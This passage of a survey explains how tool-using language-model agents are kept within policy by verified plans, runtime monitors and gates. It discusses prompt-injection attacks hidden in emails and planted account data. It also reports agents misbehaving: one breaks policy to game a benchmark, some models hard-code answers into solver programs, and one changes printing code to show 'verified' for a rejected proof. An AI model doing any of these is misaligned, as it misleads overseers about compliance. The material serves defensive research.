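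In He and colleagues' main example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent must first confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The draft plan has three steps:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. Cancel if the answer is 24 or less, and refuse otherwise.

The draft follows the 24-hour rule but leaves out the check for flights already flown. Soteria translates the draft into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and checks three properties.

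The first is that every call satisfies its tool contract. A contract consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. If Σ(s) is everything known when the plan reaches state s, g is the guard and P is the tool's precondition, the verifier must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.

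The second property is progress, which means that the plan can't get stuck between stages. Every state must be reachable, and at least one guard must hold whenever the plan gets there:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

The draft passes because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If its guards had been "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have matched neither.

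The third property is policy compliance. The rule about flown flights requires every cancellation to follow a check that found no flown flights on the same reservation. Dafny tracks the calls along each path through the plan. The path that cancels has no such check, so the draft fails. The language model receives the error and revises the plan, here by adding the missing check after the lookup.

The model can also build its plan from verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Using these sub-plans shortened the typical plan from 11 states to 8 and raised the share that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

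A second component, the executor, then carries out the plan while a monitor checks each call. If the executor tries to cancel a booking without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The executor also receives the rest of the plan as a flowchart, which shrinks as results come in. For example, once a result shows that a booking is 26 hours old, the flowchart drops the cancelling branch and leaves only the refusal.

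The executor may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan, but this can block harmless calls, such as looking up a second reservation the customer also asks about.

None of the three checks tests whether the plan gives the customer what they asked for, so a plan that refuses every request could pass. Meta-Ctrl's format mask had the same weakness and produced plans that ran but achieved almost nothing. CGPA without its cost test also had this weakness and produced feasible but expensive schedules.

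### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They also used 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve long sequences of work with files and other computer tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the average cost per task. Soteria's raw and violation-free rates are the same because it had no violations.

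| Benchmark and model | Unguarded, raw | Unguarded, violation-free | Soteria | Cost in cents, unguarded → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 3.1 → 12.5 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 2.0 → 13.4 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.6 → 13.2 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 | 31.8 → 79.6 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 3.6 → 15.4 |
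| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 45.6 | 3.1 → 13.2 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 7.4 → 19.5 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 37.0 → 64.0 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 21.2 → 3.7 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 34.1 → 8.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 97.2 → 43.1 |

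Conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, was 100% with Soteria. It was 42–90% for unguarded agents and at most 93% with three other guardrails: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

In customer service, Soteria also improved raw completion for every model. It cost about 1.7 to 7 times as much per task because it writes a new plan after each customer message. The cost per success rose less because Soteria completed more tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 in retail, Soteria lowered the cost of a violation-free success from 80 cents to 71 cents.

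Some of this gain comes from completing tasks the model would otherwise have handed off, rather than from preventing violations. In 23 retail tasks, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human colleague. In one of them, it made 11 calls to prepare an exchange and gave up on the twelfth. With a plan that named the final action, the same model completed the exchange in 11 calls.

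The other guardrails could block calls but did not provide a plan afterwards. With them, Claude Opus 4.6's raw completion in retail fell from 53.5% to between 35.1% and 44.7%. This supports the concern that blocking alone can leave an agent stuck, though each figure comes from a single attempt per task.

Soteria does less well on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded, but only five of them without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed eight, which is three more for a user who needs every rule followed but five fewer for one who cares only about the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Many of the rules concern good practice, such as listing a folder before writing a file and reading the file back afterwards. Breaking them doesn't necessarily spoil the result, so there is less to gain by enforcing them.

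He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. These are the results with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Version | Raw | Violation-free | Conformance | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 74% | 10.2 |
| With verification | 56% | 46% | 80% | 15.0 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 80% | 14.9 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 60% | 100% | 12.5 |

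A verified plan doesn't guarantee compliance, because the executor can ignore it. When the model could use sub-plans, nearly all plans passed verification, but a fifth of the tasks still contained a violation until He and colleagues added the monitor. The monitor didn't lower raw completion, which stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash while conformance rose from 58% to 100%.

The unguarded agent succeeded without violations on 34% of tasks. An unverified plan added 10 points, verification and sub-plans added 6, and the monitor added 10. One task is worth two points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. In a repeat with five runs and three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8%, AgentSpec 48.0% and the unguarded agent 35.2%. The confidence intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap, so simple checks on individual calls may provide most of the benefit for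 this model on these tasks.

### What 100% conformance means

He and colleagues count violations with the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces. The monitor blocks nearly every kind of call that would violate a formula, so 100% conformance mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The exceptions are two Toolathlon rules that require the agent to read a file after writing or editing it, because a monitor can't force a later call by blocking an earlier one. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules weren't final before the test.

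The formulas also don't match the airline's policy exactly. Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formulas accept either amount in either case. An agent could therefore overpay every delayed passenger and still have perfect conformance. Other formulas penalize harmless actions, such as looking up a reservation and then passing the customer to a human without first checking for flown flights.

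Tests of LeanGuard, the Lean-based checker described earlier, also used a language model to check runs for breaches of the benchmark's written policy. The model flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and hints, even though every call in the LeanGuard runs satisfied the formal rules. Sankar and colleagues found that some of the flags on the LeanGuard runs were the model's mistakes and others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out.

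Raw completion is better evidence here because it doesn't depend on Soteria's formulas. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria matched or beat the best raw completion of every alternative with all four models. But the benchmark's scoring also misses some policy violations. In one task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the policy doesn't permit. The agent received full marks because the final database matched what the benchmark expected.

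### When a block saves the task

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement without a verified plan. Their system, FORGE, checks each call against rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. One airline rule blocks a cancellation unless the ticket is in business class, the airline cancelled the flight, the customer booked within the last 24 hours, or the customer's insurance covers the reason.

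FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its rules can follow chains of influence of any length, as in

Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) and Tainted(e′).

If an email depends on a summary and the summary depends on an untrusted document, the email is tainted too. Another rule can then block any tainted email that contains secrets and is addressed to an outsider.

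Palumbo and colleagues ran each of three models four times on every airline and retail task in τ²-bench. The table gives average raw completion. A task counts as blocked for a model if FORGE stopped at least one call in the four runs.

| Tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, blocked (33 of 150) | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, not blocked | 84.8% | 84.8% |
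| Retail, all | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, blocked (72 of 342) | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, not blocked | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Apart from chance, a checker can affect only the tasks in which it blocks something. The change in completion is therefore

share of tasks with a block × (completion with the block − completion without it).

For the airline, this is 22% × 31.1 points, or 6.8 points, which is the whole improvement. The retail gain is smaller mainly because the models completed most of the blocked tasks even without FORGE. With FORGE, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, but FORGE blocked the model on only two of the 50 tasks, so the drop is probably due to chance.

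Simpler checks help show why blocking an action can improve completion so much. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short programs, which they call gates, to the airline tasks. Each gate reads the database before a tool call and rejects the call if it would break a particular rule. Without the gates, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without any error from a tool. The cancellation tool, for example, would cancel a reservation even if the policy forbade it, so the task had already failed and the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

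The gates raised completion from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, completion rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

In one task, the customer lies about their booking to get a refund. The gate checks the database, not the customer's claim. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

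### When a block gains nothing

Blocking a rule violation can't improve task success if the task would have succeeded anyway. In 17 of the unguarded retail runs that Palumbo and colleagues audited, the agent looked up products before confirming the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still received full marks. In another test, agents searched a drug database 40 times without the required approval. FORGE prevented this and told the agents to register first, which they did. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

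Blocking invalid calls also adds little when the tool already rejects them. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, tested the model Llama 4 Maverick on 200 tasks that require several function calls. Working from unchecked plans, it completed 148 tasks, 138 of them after at least one invalid call. In one example, the agent tried to remove a contact without the necessary identifier, got an error, looked up the identifier and tried again. An error like this wastes a step but doesn't damage anything.

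Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from gates on eight retail tasks where the tools already enforced many of the same rules. Task completion fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

### When the rule is wrong or too broad

The same bug shows how a mistaken rule can turn a recoverable error into a failure. Reddy and colleagues compared every block on the airline tasks with the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered completion. Adding rules therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more successful, even if each rule looks sensible.

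A rule can also work as intended and still block too much. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. One policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. After opening an email from outside the company, for example, the agent can't send a message, even if the user asked for it. The other allows such an action if its recipient or target comes from a trusted source.

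| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With the stricter policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With the more precise policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The more precise policy completed nearly twice as many tasks and stopped almost as many attacks. Its completion rate was still 21 points lower than with prompting alone, a much larger drop than in any of the customer-service tests with FORGE.

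Sankar and colleagues found an even larger loss on another security benchmark, where they let the agent read data but not change anything. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Better planning couldn't have fixed this drop, because many of the tasks had no permitted solution. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the rate stayed at about 75%.

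The tests that ran the same tasks with and without FORGE are more informative about the harm from blocking than comparisons of runs with many blocks to runs with few. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that, on the tasks its security restrictions affected, coding agents' failed runs contained 2.7 times as many blocked actions as their successful ones. But an agent that is already failing may keep trying forbidden actions, so the extra blocks may result from the failure rather than cause it.

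### Why advice after a refusal matters

A refusal helps complete the task only if the agent then finds a better action. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o-mini kept repeating a blocked call and failed all five attempts. The gate prevented the violation each time, but the customer still didn't get the right result.

Sankar and colleagues' test is the most direct evidence on the effect of advice. Bare refusals lowered average completion, and naming the broken rule and adding a hint recovered about half of the loss. Four of the five models did better with hints than with bare refusals, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. The fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with hints, but mostly on tasks where it received no refusals and therefore saw no hints, so the hints can't explain most of the difference. The overall gain from hints was small enough to be due to chance.

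Even with hints, these fairly small models rarely recovered from a block. They also had less to gain from enforcement than the agents in the airline studies. Without LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that changed something in only 28 of 1,390 runs, about 2%.

The stronger models in the FORGE tests usually recovered from blocked calls, completing 76% of the airline runs and 82% of the retail runs in which FORGE blocked one. FORGE's refusals include an explanation of the problem and can include a suggested next step. Many of the blocked calls lacked only a lookup or the customer's confirmation, which the agent could still get. But neither Palumbo and colleagues nor Reddy and colleagues tested refusals without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of their gains came from the advice. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared blocking alone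 with blocking plus help finding a safe alternative, for agents whose tools had failed. The help raised one model's completion rate by 22 points, but the benefit varied between models.

A plan written in advance can provide this advice only while it still fits the situation. Rezaeian and colleagues had a language model check plans before execution and found no consistent benefit on airline and retail tasks, possibly because customers' replies made the plans out of date. Soteria may have done better because it replans after every message, although its formal verifier and monitor could also explain the difference.

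Whether enforcement raises completion therefore depends on the two rates in the formula above. Completion without the block is low when a tool would silently carry out a mistake that can't be undone. Completion with the block is high when the rule is accurate, a permitted way to reach the goal exists, and the agent can find it, alone or with help. An airline agent with well-tested refund rules can meet all these conditions. An agent banned from all actions after it reads outside email can't, so its owner has to accept fewer completed tasks or write a more precise rule.

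## What the guarantee rests on

A more precise rule helps only if its formal version means what the airline intended. A certificate shows that one verifier or solver found that a plan satisfies a specification. Whether the plan works also depends on whether the specification is right, the program made no mistake, and the world behaves as the specification assumes. Published error rates for these parts differ enormously, and some of the highest are for specifications that language models wrote.

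### Formulas that parse but mean the wrong thing

A solver can check whether a formula is well formed, but not whether it means the same as the sentence it came from. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a system that helps small models translate English requirements into temporal logic. In the best configuration for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 92.8% of the formulas were well formed and 67.1% were correct, so more than a quarter of the well-formed formulas had the wrong meaning. Larger models probably do better, but the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a rate of such errors below 10% for open-ended tasks.

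*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists 137 errors in failed translations, only two of them syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the requirement was violated. If the formula for the airline's cancellation rule omits the condition about flights already flown, the verifier will certify refunds for half-used tickets, and its output will look normal.

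The output format affects how many of these errors go undetected. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested small models on customers' orders. In one format, a Qwen model wrote a readable but wrong order 10.3% of the time. In a format that kept the customers' own wording, such as "no onions", it did so 4.5% of the time, partly because it no longer had to turn "no" into a logical symbol. This format produced more unreadable outputs, but those failures can at least be detected.

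Some wrong formulas are also trivially true, so a correct proof of one is no evidence for the original statement. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined mathematical statements that seven systems had translated into Lean. A check of their meaning rejected 145 statements that Lean had accepted, and a further review found translation errors in 132 of those. Some of the mistranslated statements were true regardless of what the original meant, and others rested on assumptions that could never hold.

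### A refund policy in logic

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes ARc, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policy. A language model first translates the policy into rules for an SMT solver. Three language models then each translate the chatbot's answer into a premise and a conclusion, such as "the airline cancelled the flight" and "the passenger can get a refund". If the three translations agree, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules.

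The main test used rules that no person had corrected.

| | ARc approved | ARc did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for ARc, defined as one minus the share of all 1,689 decisions that were wrong approvals. Soundness as used so far allows no wrong approvals. Ten of ARc's 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. An and colleagues argue that a company with thousands of chats a day mainly needs to know how often a request ends in a wrong approval, and that the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. That's reasonable for the company, but someone relying on an approval needs the 5.6% figure.

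AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" and "provable assurance". In An and colleagues' test, accuracy in the ordinary sense (the share of all decisions that were right) was 42.4%.

They also tried ARc on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model turned both passages into unconditional rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both owed a refund and not owed one. In logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a checker that didn't test for contradictions could have certified either answer. ARc runs that test first, and it reported the two conflicting rules.

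Reviewers then spent several hours correcting the rules. Some problems were in the policy itself, which is unclear about whether a passenger delayed by five hours can travel and still claim a refund. Two of ARc's 13 approvals were wrong with the original rules, compared with none of 20 with the corrected ones, and the share of valid answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Twenty approvals are too few to establish much, since a true error rate of 14% would still produce no errors about 5% of the time. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while making corrections.

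### Checking a translation without an answer key

Most companies have no correct formal version of their rules against which to check a translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. An SMT solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The formulas matched for between 44.7% and 66.2% of 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, depending on the model and the type of law. When GPT-5.2 did the translation and repairs and Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty step, the share that matched rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules.

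The two formulas can match even when both are wrong. If the first drops the condition about flown flights, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second formula. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. It classified the English version as unrelated to the original or contradicting it for about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched, compared with 28% of the rest. These figures are rough because that model also makes mistakes.

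Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeryTrace* that a model that sees a faulty draft while writing the constraints may also be biased by it and leave out the constraint the draft violates. Their system therefore has a model extract the constraints from the user's request alone. Any design that checks a drafted plan against constraints from a language model could do the same with little extra work.

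### Programs that already contain the answer

When a model writes constraints for a solver, the solver is supposed to do the search. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. The models had to write either a formal description for a solver or a Python program that would search for the answer. In 85% of the attempts, the model had already tried values in its reasoning, often until it had a complete answer.

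Usually this wasted effort, because the program then searched again from scratch. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) used at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of those simply printed it. For the battery, one of those 47 might print "discharge, discharge, charge, charge" without testing it against the limits.

When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs produced a correct result, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search. When the answer was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed, so testing the output can't show that a program did no searching. A hard-coded result is no more reliable than a plan the model drafted directly.

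Forty of the 47 hard-coded programs came from one model writing Python for one task, so the problem may be rare with a real solver. Instructions not to solve the problem in advance reduced hard-coding by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues found that hiding the numbers from the model worked much better, removing 97% of the hard-coding without lowering accuracy. For example, the prompt might contain only "capacity" and "starting charge", and the program would receive the values 10 and 6 when it ran. A separate verifier would also catch a wrong hard-coded plan, provided the verifier doesn't take its constraints from the same program.

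### Rules that a monitor cannot check

Even a perfect translator can't turn every policy into a rule about an agent's calls. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran recordings of agents through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic with data and time limits. One of their rules is

□∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫approved(a)),

where □ means "always" and ⧫ means "at some earlier point". It requires an approval before any deletion or similar action.

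Five such rules caught 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which harmless-looking calls add up to something harmful. Kekatos and colleagues then repeated the test with other monitors, including one with a formally verified core, and all of them flagged the same 347. The rules didn't cover the final action in the other 136 attacks, so a better monitor with the same rules would have missed them too.

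In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm depends on what a text means. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but it can't check whether the medical advice in it is dangerous. R-Judge, another set of recordings, consists mostly of such cases, and the rules caught only 23.6% of its unsafe runs. A language model can judge the text, but its judgement doesn't prove that the text is safe.

Other rules are easy to write but need information that the recording lacks. "Consent must be less than 24 hours old" requires timestamps, and none of the three security benchmarks in the study had any. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message and cannot later approve a proposed action, so the approval rule flags every action of the relevant type. The five rules together flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Customer service is more promising, since customers in recordings from τ-bench gave explicit permission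 before a change in 52.5% of conversations. A designer who wants to enforce approval has to make the agent ask for it.

### What a few false acceptances do

A verifier for the battery's limits can be exact. For a constraint such as "a reasonable transfer time", a designer may have to use a learned checker that sometimes accepts invalid plans. Let p be the share of drafts that are valid, a the share of valid drafts that the checker accepts, and f the share of invalid drafts that it accepts. The share of accepted plans that are wrong is

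(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pa).

If 10% of 1,000 drafts are valid, and the checker accepts all of them along with 2% of the invalid ones, it accepts 100 valid plans and 18 invalid ones. About 15% of the accepted plans are then invalid. The table shows how much this share depends on the drafter's success rate. The first row uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate in the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

| Valid drafts | Accepted plans that are wrong |
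|---|---|
| 68% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 66.4% |

When the model can't solve a problem, retrying increases the chance that an unsound checker will accept an invalid plan. A sound verifier would reject every draft. If the checker wrongly accepts 2% of invalid drafts and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten invalid drafts passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With 50 drafts, the probability is 64%.

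Rejecting many valid plans also makes approvals less reliable. In a test where two thirds of the answers were valid, ARc approved 14.9% of the valid answers and 1.8% of the others. If only 10% had been valid, more than half of its approvals would have been wrong at the same rates.

*Beyond Compilation* applies the same arithmetic to rejections. If 2% of translations are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of those but also rejects 10% of the correct ones, about 84% of its rejections are false alarms. As the drafter improves, a mediocre checker can therefore end up rejecting mostly correct translations.

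### Verifiers that language models write

In *SBCO*, Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026) had language models write a checking program for each constraint in travel and shopping tasks. They scored the programs on plans that the benchmark had already graded, measuring precision (the share of a checker's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real violations that it catches).

| Travel constraint | Precision | Recall |
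|---|---|---|
| Total cost within budget | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest-rated hotel | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reasonable transfer time | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Restaurant closest to an attraction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models could write reliable checks for simple sums and comparisons, but not for distances missing from the data or standards nobody had defined. The check on transfer time never raised a false alarm, but it missed 83% of the violations.

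Kulkarni and colleagues kept a checker if its precision was at least 0.80 and its recall at least 0.55. Those thresholds are reasonable for improving plans, and the average travel score rose from 76 to 84. But a checker that can miss 45% of violations can't certify a plan, and the share of travel tasks that the agent solved completely rose only from 28% to 30%. Because the shopping benchmark's score didn't penalize extra items, the process produced a program that added missing products to the cart but never removed any.

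Perfect recall on a small test is weak evidence of a checker's reliability. A checker that catches all 30 violations in a test could still miss nearly 10% of those it meets later. It would have to catch 149 out of 149 to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 2%.

### Solver bugs and proofs of "unsat"

Solvers have bugs too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Tobias Philipp reports that z3 returned "unsat" for a small problem about sets that has a solution. Clasp, a solver for logic programs, reported a result as optimal when a better one existed. The solvers' maintainers fixed several of the bugs within days of Philipp's reports.

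A wrong "unsat" is harder to catch than a bad plan, because a verifier has nothing to run. For the battery, such a mistake might only mean going without a plan. But Soteria verifies its plans with Dafny, which has the solver search for a counterexample. Dafny treats "unsat" as proof that there is none, so the same kind of bug could lead it to certify an unsafe plan.

A small example shows how a checkable proof of "unsat" works. Take four conditions on two yes-or-no choices, x and y:

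1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, condition 1 requires y and condition 2 forbids it, so x must be true. Then condition 3 requires y and condition 4 forbids it, so no choice satisfies all four. The proof names the conditions behind each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be much simpler than the solver.

Philipp's tests included 206 proofs about yes-or-no problems, which took up 21 GB in total. The largest was 4.6 GB. AI agents wrote the new checker for these proofs and a machine-checked proof that it accepts only real refutations. On the larger files, the new checker was as fast as the fastest unverified checker when both used one processor thread, and with eight threads it took 38% of that checker's time.

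For z3, Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 answers from a set of program-verification problems. Certification took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for the original verification, roughly doubling the total time. The format covers only the kinds of reasoning those problems needed, so someone using z3 for planning might get "not certified" for a correct answer.

It helps to verify the checker as well, because checkers can have bugs. An older, widely used proof checker, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because a leading zero marks a base-8 number in some programming languages. As a result, it accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution.

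The new checkers still depend on the core of the proof assistant Isabelle, on compilers, and on the code that reads the input and prints the verdict. During development, a review found a case where two programs interpreted the same symbol differently, so a false result was certified. In a later test, an agent changed the printing code so that it could display "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected. Philipp's system now blocks both, but it can't prove that the specification matches what its author meant.

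### When the world differs from the model

A certificate applies only to the predicted world, so a valid plan can still fail in the real one, as some of Meta-Ctrl's plans did on the robot arm.

Suppose the battery's meter can be wrong by 0.5 kWh. The plan "charge, charge, discharge, charge" should fill the battery to exactly 10 kWh after hour 2, but if the battery starts with 6.5 kWh instead of 6, it will go over capacity. The designer can allow for this error by narrowing the limits to 0.5 and 9.5 kWh and requiring 5.5 kWh at the end. The checker then rejects this plan, but the other two feasible plans still pass.

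Errors also build up over time. If the charge can drift from the prediction by 0.1 kWh an hour, a 24-hour plan needs an extra margin of 2.4 kWh by the end, nearly a quarter of the battery's capacity. With a new reading before every action, the drift since the last reading is never more than 0.1 kWh. Frequent checks therefore allow smaller margins, which rule out fewer good plans.

A margin doesn't help if cancelling an outbound flight also cancels the return and the specification doesn't mention it. Tools can also change. If the airline alters its cancellation tool to issue refunds as vouchers, but the verifier still uses the old description, every check before the call will pass. The agent can catch the change by looking up the refund afterwards and stopping if it doesn't match the specification. The first customer still gets a voucher, but stopping protects later customers. If nobody can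 undo the action, the designer has to test the tool beforehand on a copy of the system.

Such checks also depend on the source of their information. One of Kekatos and colleagues' rules allows a bank transfer only if the recipient appears in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all unapproved transfers, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% of harmless banking runs to 24%, but it also caught fewer successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). An attacker could make 94% of the flagged transfers appear legitimate by planting a single line that looked like account data in something the agent would read.

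Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught just as many attacks as before. The rule would still fail if the attacker controlled the account system.

### How much a certificate is worth

Critics of formal guarantees can argue that proofs move mistakes into the specification, where fewer people look. An agent with a wrong refund rule will apply it every time, and each decision will still be certified. Solvers can make this worse, because a search for the cheapest plan the rules allow tends to exploit any missing rule. LLMFP's solver, for example, could cut costs by shipping negative amounts of coffee. Better solvers and checkers don't fix a wrong specification. Philipp, whose system trusts neither the agents nor the solvers, names specifications as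 the remaining risk.

Defenders can reply that an agent without formal rules also has to interpret the policy, and may do so differently each time. A formal rule stays the same, so people can test it, correct it once and reuse it, as they did with Ryanair's policy. A solver can also find cases that others have missed. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park. A chatbot said this wasn't enough, and two Claude models agreed. The solver found that the visit would cost $35.34 with prepaid credits, which the park sells at a discount.

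Some defenders of formal checking overstate what it guarantees. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues that checking financial agents with Lean effectively removes the risk of "hallucinated compliance", but it also says that the guarantee applies only to the formalized statement. Lean will reject a proof that confuses two definitions, but it can't detect that someone has formalized the wrong rule.

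The defenders' case is strongest for rules that are short, stable and in constant use, such as a battery's limits, because one careful review serves thousands of plans. It is weakest when a model translates a one-off request and nobody checks the translation, because the certificate then shows only that the plan fits the model's interpretation of the request.

Philipp gives each certified program a list of all the unverified assumptions the result depends on. A planning system could do the same. For the battery, the list would include a capacity of 10 kWh, a charging rate of 2 kWh an hour and a meter accurate to within 0.5 kWh, all of which the battery's owner could check.

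## Where these designs are used and where they are proposed

Companies already use formal checks routinely, but mostly on documents and single actions. A language model has planned two drives for a Mars rover, and engineers checked those plans by simulation and review, not by proof. The power-system results of 2026 come from simulation, and certified AI controllers for critical infrastructure are still proposals.

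| Stage | Case | Who drafts | Kind of check | After a rejection | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Plans for charging points | whoever writes the proposal; a model extracts the values | proof against translated rules, then human review | an engineer decides | hours |
| In use | Agents' tool calls | language model | exact test against written rules | the call doesn't run | a moment in a conversation |
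| Trial | Mars rover routes | language model | simulation and human review | engineers edit the route | hours |
| Simulation | Batteries and power stations | language model or simple rule | proof against a simulated system | the solver acts | up to an hour |
| Simulation | Highway driving | rules from a language model | prediction with a learned model | fallback action | 50 milliseconds |
| Proposal | Controllers for power grids | trained controller | proof of a limit on risk | the controller stays out of use | no fixed limit |

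### Checks in daily use

Amazon's delivery arm, Amazon Logistics, uses the service behind ARc to review plans for electric vehicle charging points. According to AWS, an engineer used to spend about eight hours comparing each proposal with regional regulations and internal standards, such as those for cable sizes and electrical loads. Now Anthropic's model Claude extracts the values from the proposal, and the service tests them against rules translated from the standards. This takes minutes. An engineer makes the final decision, and can correct a value and rerun the check.

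The proof covers only the values that Claude extracts. If a drawing specifies a 10 mm² cable and Claude reads 16 mm², the service can correctly prove that a 16 mm² cable meets the standard without checking the one in the drawing. Claude also shows where it found each value, so the engineer has a chance to catch such a mistake.

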